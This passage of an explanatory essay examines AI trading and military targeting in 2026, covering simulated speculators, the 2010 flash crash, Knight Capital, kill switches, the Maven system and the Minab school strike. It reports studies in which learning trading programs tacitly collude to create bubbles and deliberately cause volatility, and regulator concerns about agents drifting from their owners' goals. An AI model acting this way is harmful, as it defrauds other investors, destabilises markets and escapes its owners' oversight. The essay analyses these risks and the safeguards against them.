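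Batch auctions would probably not help. The simulated market already trades in rounds at a single price, so speed gave no advantage, and the programs still learned to restrain their trading.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Each asset in that study lasted for one round, so nobody could drive up its price and sell it later. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a newer model where this is possible. It adds trend-following investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also includes traders who would normally bet against a mispriced asset but have limited means to do so.

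Suppose several AI speculators buy shares in a company at an average price of $104, although each is worth only $100. Their buying raises the price, which attracts trend followers, who push it to $115. The speculators then sell to them at an average of $110 and make $6 a share. When the price falls back to $100, the trend followers take the loss. The speculators can also do the reverse, by starting a fall and buying cheaply from people who panic.

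Cooperation is harder here than in the earlier study because, once the price is high, every speculator wants to sell before the others do. It is also hard to punish a speculator who spoils the plan early, since no large bubble then forms. Dou reports that reinforcement-learning programs with a planning component still found a way to cooperate, without communicating or sharing an intention, by using a more elaborate version of the price threats in the earlier study. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles, profited from them and made the market much less stable.

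Speculators can exploit a trend without AI. The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had already shown in theory that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend followers, and *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the same result for programs that learn. Newer simulations also show that programs can discover how to do this together. The Bank of England's financial policy committee has raised a similar concern, arguing in a report that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

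These profits last only while there are trend followers to exploit, and people who keep losing money may give up or learn. But AI traders could take their place. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models adopted the mental shortcuts of the human investors whose writing they had learned from, and acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. If ordinary investors hand their savings to models like these, speculators that plan better could keep profiting from the models' predictable trades. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and nobody has yet tested the planning speculators against such models.

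### When trading profit would become political power

To turn trading profit into political power, a firm would have to stay ahead after its rivals had improved their own systems. Medallion stayed ahead for three decades. The firm would also need markets large enough to absorb its growing wealth, or a second investment nearly as good as the first. Medallion had neither, so its owners became extremely rich but came nowhere near owning a large share of the market.

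Extreme wealth can still buy influence, and Zuckerman puts Medallion's total trading gains at more than $100 billion. But the fund's owners would need to share political goals to combine that influence. Robert Mercer, then one of Renaissance's two chief executives, was a leading supporter of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, while Simons was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, so profits from the same fund supported both parties. Their spending may have given very rich people more influence over everyone else, but it did not give Renaissance control of the government. To gain that control, a firm would have to change policy through its spending in ways that other wealthy interests could not cancel out.

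A trading firm might gain power more directly than through campaign donations if its AI could outmanoeuvre public institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. This could put central banks at a disadvantage when they deal with traders. Suppose a central bank is trying to stop its currency from falling. A firm whose AI could predict how long the bank would keep trying could profit from betting against the currency, and might force the bank to abandon its policy sooner.

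Brunnermeier's argument is theoretical, and it complicates the claim that AI trading concentrates power. If people cannot understand what such an agent will do, its owner may not either. The firm could then have plenty of money but no say over policy, like the fund whose owners could not stop it betting against their own currency.

The firm would also have to protect itself from the government. It needs exchanges to accept its orders, banks to hold its money and courts to enforce its contracts. A government that sees the firm as a threat can tax its profits, limit its positions or change the rules of trading. A firm that keeps its wealth in financial assets is easier to stop this way than a president who already commands an army.

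## Whether people can supervise trading at machine speed

A faulty trading program can do great damage in minutes, far less time than a government needs to rewrite the rules of trading, which can take months. Two American failures, in 2010 and 2012, give a good idea of what people can do within minutes. The programs followed fixed instructions and were much simpler than today's AI, but investigators reconstructed both events almost minute by minute.

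### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts like the E-mini, investigated the day's trading. According to their joint findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the firm gave the sale to an algorithm at 2:32 p.m. The algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

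That rule treats heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the algorithm therefore sells 900 in the next. If fast trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume might rise to 40,000. The algorithm would sell 3,600, although nobody new wants to own them.

Something similar happened that afternoon. Fast traders bought many of the first contracts and began selling them at about 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Meanwhile, other buyers were withdrawing. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that buyers had been ready to take about 100,000 contracts that morning but only about 1,000 at the worst moment. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

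An automatic rule at the exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading in E-minis for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers then returned, and the price recovered over the next ten minutes even though the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The exchange's staff had written the rule in advance, so it took effect without anyone deciding that afternoon to pause the market.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and hundreds of shares and funds then collapsed, some to a penny or less. Many trading firms told the SEC they had stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were right. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying at the first price would have prevented the further fall, but nobody was confident enough to buy.

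People therefore had time to make one decision, to stop trading. This was sensible for each firm, but it left fewer buyers for everyone else. Finding out what was wrong took far longer. The SEC needed until mid-August just to put the share-trading data into a single database.

The same investment firm had once sold 75,000 contracts without a crash. According to the regulators' findings, it combined several algorithms with manual trading that time and took more than five hours. In May 2010 the firm could have kept people involved, but it chose a faster method, and the algorithm sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

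### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of old software it had forgotten to delete. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which give this sequence:

1. Knight used to have a program called Power Peg, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. A counter told it to stop once it had traded enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
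2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting which had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. Power Peg started up and kept sending orders, with no counter to stop it.

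From 8:01 that morning, Knight's staff received 97 automatic emails about an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large holdings building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

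They looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old program started up on those too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. At a steady pace, it would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second, so only software could have enforced that limit. But disconnecting the system after five minutes would have avoided about eight ninths of the unwanted trades. Knight's staff could have acted fast enough to prevent most of the loss, but they had no instructions on when to disconnect and did not understand what was happening.

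Shutting down its automated trading would have worked for Knight Capital because the fault lay in one firm, but in the 2010 flash crash so many firms stopped trading at once that the shutdowns contributed to the crash.

Modern AI could make both kinds of failure easier or harder to manage. An AI monitor might have read and understood all 97 emails. But Knight's engineers were looking for a fault in code they could read and delete, while an AI agent that makes a bad series of trades may have no faulty line to remove.

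### What happens when many programs trade alike

The danger in 2010 came from many firms reacting to the same prices. Herding, in which many traders or programs make the same trade at the same time, can have a similar effect even if every program works as intended. Suppose $N$ programs each place orders that vary from day to day by a typical amount $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. Their combined order then varies by

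$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sigma\sqrt{N+N(N-1)\rho}$$

If 100 programs trade independently, $\rho$ is 0 and their total varies by 10 times as much as one program's order, because most purchases and sales cancel out. At a correlation of 0.05, the total varies by about 24 times as much, and at 0.5, by $\sqrt{5050}$, or about 71 times as much. If one program's order typically varies by $1 million, a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical swing in the total from $10 million to about $71 million. This is about the same swing that two independent traders would produce if each placed orders 50 times as large.

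It is uncertain whether real AI traders would behave this way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a test first used on finance professionals. Each participant had some private information and could see what others had done. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so they were less likely to copy others.

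But programs can trade alike without copying one another. Two agents built on the same model may process the same news in the same way and both sell, even if they have no contact with each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, cites a simulated market in which similar instructions led to similar trades. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

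Similar trades can also improve a market if the programs are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. But the models did not have to be very good to improve on random trading.

### When it matters that everyone uses the same model

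Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage people's savings. The agents could hold cash and shares in 20 large American companies, with price movements taken from 33 years of real data. Each agent used a model from one of a few providers to decide which shares it preferred. Based on the providers' shares of chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had about 80%, the agents' opinions were about as varied as those of two independent investors. This is nearly the same as the example with a correlation of 0.5.

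Many of the agents also followed automatic rules for limiting risk. A common one holds the fraction

$$\ell=\min\left(1,\frac{\text{target volatility}}{\text{measured volatility}}\right)$$

of the client's usual investment in shares, where volatility is how much prices have been moving. If the target is 15% and measured volatility rises to 30%, the agent sells half the shares. Its sales push prices down and can make measured volatility rise further, so other agents following the same rule sell too.

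Kohli measured the five-day drop that the agents' own trading caused. In the worst 1% of cases, the drop was at least 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. These drops were roughly one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers, which rated shares the same way but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days for different clients.

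Having most agents use one model did not make these market-wide drops worse. An agent that wants shares in one company usually sells shares in another to buy them, which moves money within the market, whereas the risk rules make agents sell shares in general. Using one model did affect individual shares, because agents with similar opinions crowded into the same ones.

A fault at one provider also did more damage when that provider served most of the agents. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% if the provider served 80% of agents, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the agents of every provider received the false information, having ten providers made no difference.

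When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. The agents did not deepen the longer decline of 2008, because they sold early and resumed buying before prices reached the bottom. The agents are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes, when people have the least time to intervene.

These results depend on how Kohli built the simulation. The agents follow rules and are not language models, and no other investors step in to buy cheap shares or sell ahead of them. Each agent's opinions shift its holdings around a fixed long-term plan. If a popular chatbot told all its users to move their savings into cash, the chatbot's market share could matter a great deal, as it did when one provider received false information. The simulation supports the claim that identical risk rules are dangerous more strongly than the claim that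 relying on one model is safe.

### What regulators and traders expected in 2026

Central bankers have started to plan for markets in which people do not approve each trade. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). Breeden was concerned that agents responding alike to the same events could make a crisis worse, especially if they drifted from the goals their owners had set. The Bank was running simulations with other institutions to find out which features make agents herd.

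This was a change of tone, as the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, Seers pointed out in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. As recently as October 2025, it did not yet see any systemic risk from AI. In January 2026 a committee of MPs accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, of a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank had rejected the charge in a letter, pointing to its testing of AI risks.

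In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee used the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) to examine what could happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information or to one another, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

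Traders were less worried. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and because personal relationships matter in their work. People whose jobs are at stake may not be the best judges of this, but Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden thought this could change quickly, however, and a firm that sees a rival profit from autonomous trading has the same reason to follow as the countries in the delegation game.

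### Which safeguards leave a person deciding

Few safeguards would let a person judge a trade before it happens. Most either apply a decision that somebody made earlier or stop the machine.

| Safeguard | What people decide | What happens during a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The largest order or total position, in advance | Software blocks orders over the limit |
| Five-second pause | The trigger, in advance | Software stops trading and restarts it |
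| Fifteen-minute halt | The trigger in advance, and what to do next | Software stops trading, and people have time to think |
| Firm's kill switch | Whether to disconnect | The firm stops sending orders but keeps its positions |
| Market-wide kill switch | Whether to stop trading everywhere, if an official controls it | Everyone stops, including buyers |
| Slower selling | Whether to let a sale continue | The program sells in stages |
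| Named managers' liability | How much to let the machine do | Nothing directly |

Pre-trade limits would have been the best protection for Knight. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to block orders that exceeded their financial limits, but Knight had not connected its limits to the software that sent orders. Such limits do much less to prevent herding. If 100 firms each sold $41 million of E-minis, together they would match the sale that set off the 2010 crash, yet each could be within a $50 million limit.

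A circuit breaker pauses trading across firms after a sharp price move. Berman argued that the 2010 crash was so chaotic partly because each firm had its own kind of pause and stopped trading at a different time. The SEC responded to the crash with a trial that paused trading in any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later adopted price bands, which prevent trades too far from recent prices.

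A pause in trading gives people back control only if it is long enough for them to act. The Chicago exchange that ended the 2010 crash has since added another automatic pause. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that traders have a few seconds to enter, change or cancel orders before trading in a contract fully returns to normal. That is enough time for programs to respond, but barely enough for a person to read the notice. The 15-minute halt after a 7% fall in the American market gives a fund manager time to check the news, call a colleague and switch off an agent. Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would slow the fastest traders without giving people any time to think.

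A firm's kill switch leaves a person with a real decision, but often only between poor outcomes. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned hundreds of millions of dollars of shares it did not want. Somebody also has to recognise the emergency, which took Knight's staff 45 minutes. Wiener's old objection to stop buttons applies here, although clear instructions on when to press one would have made a large difference.

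Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch for the whole market, for use if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To use it, an official would have to decide within minutes that AI was to blame, whereas the SEC needed months to reconstruct the 2010 crash. Switching off only the AI agents could also make a crash worse. On the day of the 2010 crash, 17 fast trading firms accounted for 40–50% of the value of shares traded, and the collapse deepened as firms withdrew. If AI agents come to play a similar role, switching them off would remove many buyers as well as sellers. Halting all trading avoids this problem and does not require anyone to know the cause.

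Slower selling looks more promising than any kind of switch. In Kohli's simulation, spreading sales over five days cut the worst market-wide drops by 24%, and giving agents different risk thresholds cut them by 52%. Combining both with a cap on the agents' daily trading cut them by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Increasing the number of AI providers had no effect. The tightest cap alone did nearly as well as the combination, but it was in force on more than half the days. Kohli tested only the effect on prices, but spreading a sale over five days would also give a client or manager four nights to cancel the rest.

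Making named managers liable works before and after a crisis. British regulators can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives managers a personal reason to ask, before switching an agent on, what it may do. It is less clear which steps are reasonable when nobody can predict the agent's behaviour in detail.

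An executive's certification can also become a formality. American rules required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the law. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this differed from the required certification. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. All of them believed the firm was complying. The SEC brought its case against the firm alone.

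Liability could still make human review the more profitable choice for trading firms. In the delegation game, each side gained 1 point by handing its decisions to AI, whatever its rival did. An average penalty of more than 1 point for delegating would outweigh that gain. A regulator can impose the same penalty on every trading firm in the country, whereas rival armies have no common regulator.

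## Who decides when AI helps choose military targets

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American commanders used the Maven Smart System to help choose what to bomb. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the military's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI was turning hours or days of work into seconds. But he added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

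Formally, the AI recommends targets and humans approve them. The campaign hit a primary school on its first morning, which makes it a difficult case for judging how much human approval matters in practice.

### A target's path through Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The American software company Palantir has since turned it into a system that covers most of the planning for a strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the main steps, which this section illustrates with an invented example, an Iranian air-defence radar mounted on a truck.

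Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. An image-recognition model might pick out a radar truck in a photograph, and a signal from the same place would support the identification. The system then supplies the truck's coordinates and ranks it among other targets, perhaps above a warehouse because American aircraft are due to fly past.

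Next, Maven works out which unit is best placed to attack and suggests a route and a weapon. An officer can go through all this on one screen, whereas commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems. After the strike, the software reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes, which could include a radar that survived.

People are supposed to vet targets before anyone fires. The Washington Post reports that officers nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Intelligence staff also keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*.

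Reports disagree about what the language model did. Maven has included Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, since late 2024, though the Pentagon has been replacing it after a dispute over limits on its use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude did not recommend targets directly and mainly helped the operator work with Maven's other software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude's job was to scan and summarise documents.

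Defense One's account fits Maven's history better, because the system could combine data and assess damage before it included any language model. The figure of 1,000 is also so close to the number of targets US forces hit that day that it may describe the whole system's output. But a model that only writes summaries can still affect what an officer approves. If ten reports mention a building and the summary omits the only one that calls it a clinic, the officer may never learn of that report.

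### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

A proper check takes time. As The Intercept (2026) reported, it means corroborating the target with other intelligence and looking for civilians nearby, as close to real time as possible. Suppose this takes one person 30 minutes. Reviewing 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, and to do it all in one day a command would need

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 0.5\text{ hours}}{24\text{ hours}}\approx 21$$

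reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Over the whole 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, which would need only seven reviewers at a time. A large military command could find that many people, so the number of strikes does not by itself prove that the reviews were careless.

The time available to review each target depends on how many people share the work. If one commander individually approved all 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, each would get about 86 seconds. With five reviewers on duty throughout the day and the targets divided among them, each target would get about seven minutes.

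Planners can also do most of the work before a war starts. The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. Spread over the 30 days before the first strike, the same 500 hours would be less than 17 hours a day, which three people could share. If each target needed only a five-minute check on the day of the strike, four reviewers on duty would be enough.

The drawback is that old approvals go out of date. Suppose 1% of sites change their use every year and the file on each one is seven years old. The number of changed sites among 1,000 would be

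$$1{,}000\times(1-0.99^{7})\approx 68$$

A five-minute check against the same old file would approve all 68. Reviewers would need recent pictures and a reason to compare them with the old ones. Albergotti's sources said people normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and anyone who notices something odd can ask for a computer comparison of satellite images. But a reviewer with an outdated file has little reason to suspect anything.

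By contrast, information about a target that appears during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher, is fresh, but nobody can vet the target weeks ahead, and it may be gone in half an hour. Faster software is most useful for these targets, which are also the ones the army is most likely to lose during a slow review.

### The strike on the Minab school

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab on the first morning of the war. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157.

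The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 it had a wall around it and its own entrances, and by 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. The American target database still listed it as a military site.

Much of the early reporting blamed people. Klare notes that officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

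This account explains well how the school came to be on the list, and the mistake could have happened without AI. TRT World recalls that flawed intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

Speed may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the days before the strike. Three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received an updated check because the operation was so large and fast. Defense One concludes that Maven let the process move faster than people could validate each step.

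The most detailed evidence comes from Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it but names AI as only one of several causes. Staff used Maven to do in minutes work that had once taken hours, and some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site.

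Several separate checks could have saved the school:

| Check | What reportedly happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | An analyst's note from 2019 never reached it | The Decoder |
| Vetting of the underlying intelligence, which is optional | It is unclear whether Central Command did it | The Decoder |
| Computer comparison of old and new images | It is unclear whether anyone asked for it | Albergotti |
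| Review by a specialist in civilian harm | None looked at the site | Erfan |
| A warning from Maven | Some staff expected one, but none came | Erfan |

The specialist's absence had more to do with staff cuts than with software. NPR (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, soon after taking office, scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and that Central Command's own team went from ten people to one.

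Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed. This supports Albergotti's argument that AI might have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. AI can strengthen human review if commanders use it to look for reasons not to strike. But militaries rarely ask for such tools, Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

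### An investigation without published findings

The Pentagon has not released its conclusions, which could help to settle how much AI contributed. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was nearly finished, and that it was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Two dozen Democratic senators later complained that investigators had reportedly submitted their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it was still unpublished.

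Crust News relays Bloomberg's description of the report, which blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI. This goes further than officials did in March, but it is a second-hand account of a document the public cannot read. "Overreliance" could mean that reviewers accepted a ranking too easily, or that they skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. The second would be closer to what Bloomberg's sources described, and would be more a failure to understand the tool than to question its advice.

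A United Nations fact-finding mission had gone further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and saying that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the report was not credible.

Even the review after the strike could have missed the mistake. The standard damage assessment checked only whether the missiles had hit and destroyed the intended target, according to the Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026), relaying CNN's reporting. By that measure, the strike on the school was a success. A system that learns only from such assessments would not learn from this strike to treat similar targets differently.

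### Whether Maven has made strikes more accurate

One case cannot show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked for a longer record and found no evidence that it had reduced harm or improved accuracy. The figures come from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets them out:

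| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were about 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Neither increase is good evidence against the software, because President Trump had just declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet a stricter standard. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not.

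In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved quickly and Maven has changed a great deal, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy in 2026. But they show why an army would have wanted an analyst to check the system's identifications at the time.

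### Lavender and the 20-second check

At Minab, the software appears to have passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier. A system Israel used in its war in Gaza reportedly made new mistakes. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the system of that name. They said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

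According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed wide use of its lists. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and felt they were only a stamp of approval.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a suspect is male would catch the wrongly marked women but almost none of the wrongly marked men. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, whereas half-hour reviews would take 18,500 hours. Lavender therefore saved much labour only if the army was willing to skip most of the checking.

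The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their claims against military records. The dispute over whether Lavender is AI or a database matters less than the dispute over how analysts reviewed the names. An analyst cannot independently examine a person's links to an armed group in 20 seconds. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would show which account of the reviews is more accurate.

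If the officers are right, this is the best evidence from war that AI displaces human decision-makers. People still approved each target, but the system in effect determined who was on the list, and their review could not correct most of its errors. However, commanders chose to accept the error rate and shorten the reviews. They could have reversed both decisions, so they themselves had not lost control of the system.

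### Who defers to a machine

Automation bias can weaken a review even when reviewers have plenty of time. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested for this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and how competent they said the adviser was.

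Participants gave an answer before they received the advice, which made it possible to see whether the advice changed their minds. The difficulty of the task, the description of the adviser and participants' general trust in AI all affected their responses. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most.

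This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could be worse than none, if it gives officers confidence in the system without teaching them when it fails. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would affect an officer in the same way. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, such as being more used to questioning technical claims.

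Like the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments, the participants were not experts. Trained analysts might do better, or they might do worse under conditions the experiment left out, such as exhaustion, a commander waiting for an answer and hundreds of targets still to review. An officer using Maven may also see the recommendation before forming an opinion, and so have no earlier answer to defend. Asking reviewers to record their own view first would bring practice closer to the experiment, though it would use some of the time Maven saves.

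### What a human approval establishes

By autumn 2026, the concern that human approval might be only a formality had reached Congress and the United Nations. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing in Washington on 16 September, with five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. None of the five represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was better evidence of the criticism than of how officers reviewed targets.

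On 20 October Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, went further, warning that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war, including in the nuclear domain (UN News, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). Geiss also called competition between states a serious obstacle to regulation, the problem the delegation game describes.

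An approval shows that somebody had the authority to stop the strike, and investigators can ask that person why they did not. With a fully autonomous weapon, there would be no such person at the moment of attack. But an approval does not show what information the officer saw, how old it was or whether there was time to question it.

Approval rates are also weak evidence of human control. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the targets, and one who never looks at them would approve 100%. In an exercise, an army could tell the two apart by adding 50 targets it knows are wrong, such as schools labelled as weapons depots. The perfect reviewer would reject all 50 and the other none. Results from such exercises would be much better evidence of human control than Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions.

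Approving targets one at a time can also leave out the most important judgement, which is whether forces should strike. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British doctrine assigns this question to a policy adviser, while a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful. A lawful strike might still break up an alliance or turn a local population against the army. Maven can speed up the search for targets, but finding them faster does not make the policy adviser's judgement easier.

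The same is true of a whole campaign, because people could approve thousands of targets correctly and still not know whether destroying them would end the war. Steven Feldstein, one of the witnesses at the hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that American forces had hit most of the targets on their list. But in late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

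Trump decided to start the war, and Hegseth decided to cut the staff who checked for civilians. AI made neither decision, so the claim that it displaces human decision-makers fits the officers who checked targets much better than it fits the people at the top. The same facts give some support to the claim that AI concentrates power. Leaders could order far more strikes in a day than their reviewers could examine by older methods, and Central Command had only one specialist left who might object to a target, down from ten.

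## How language models behave as military planners and crisis leaders

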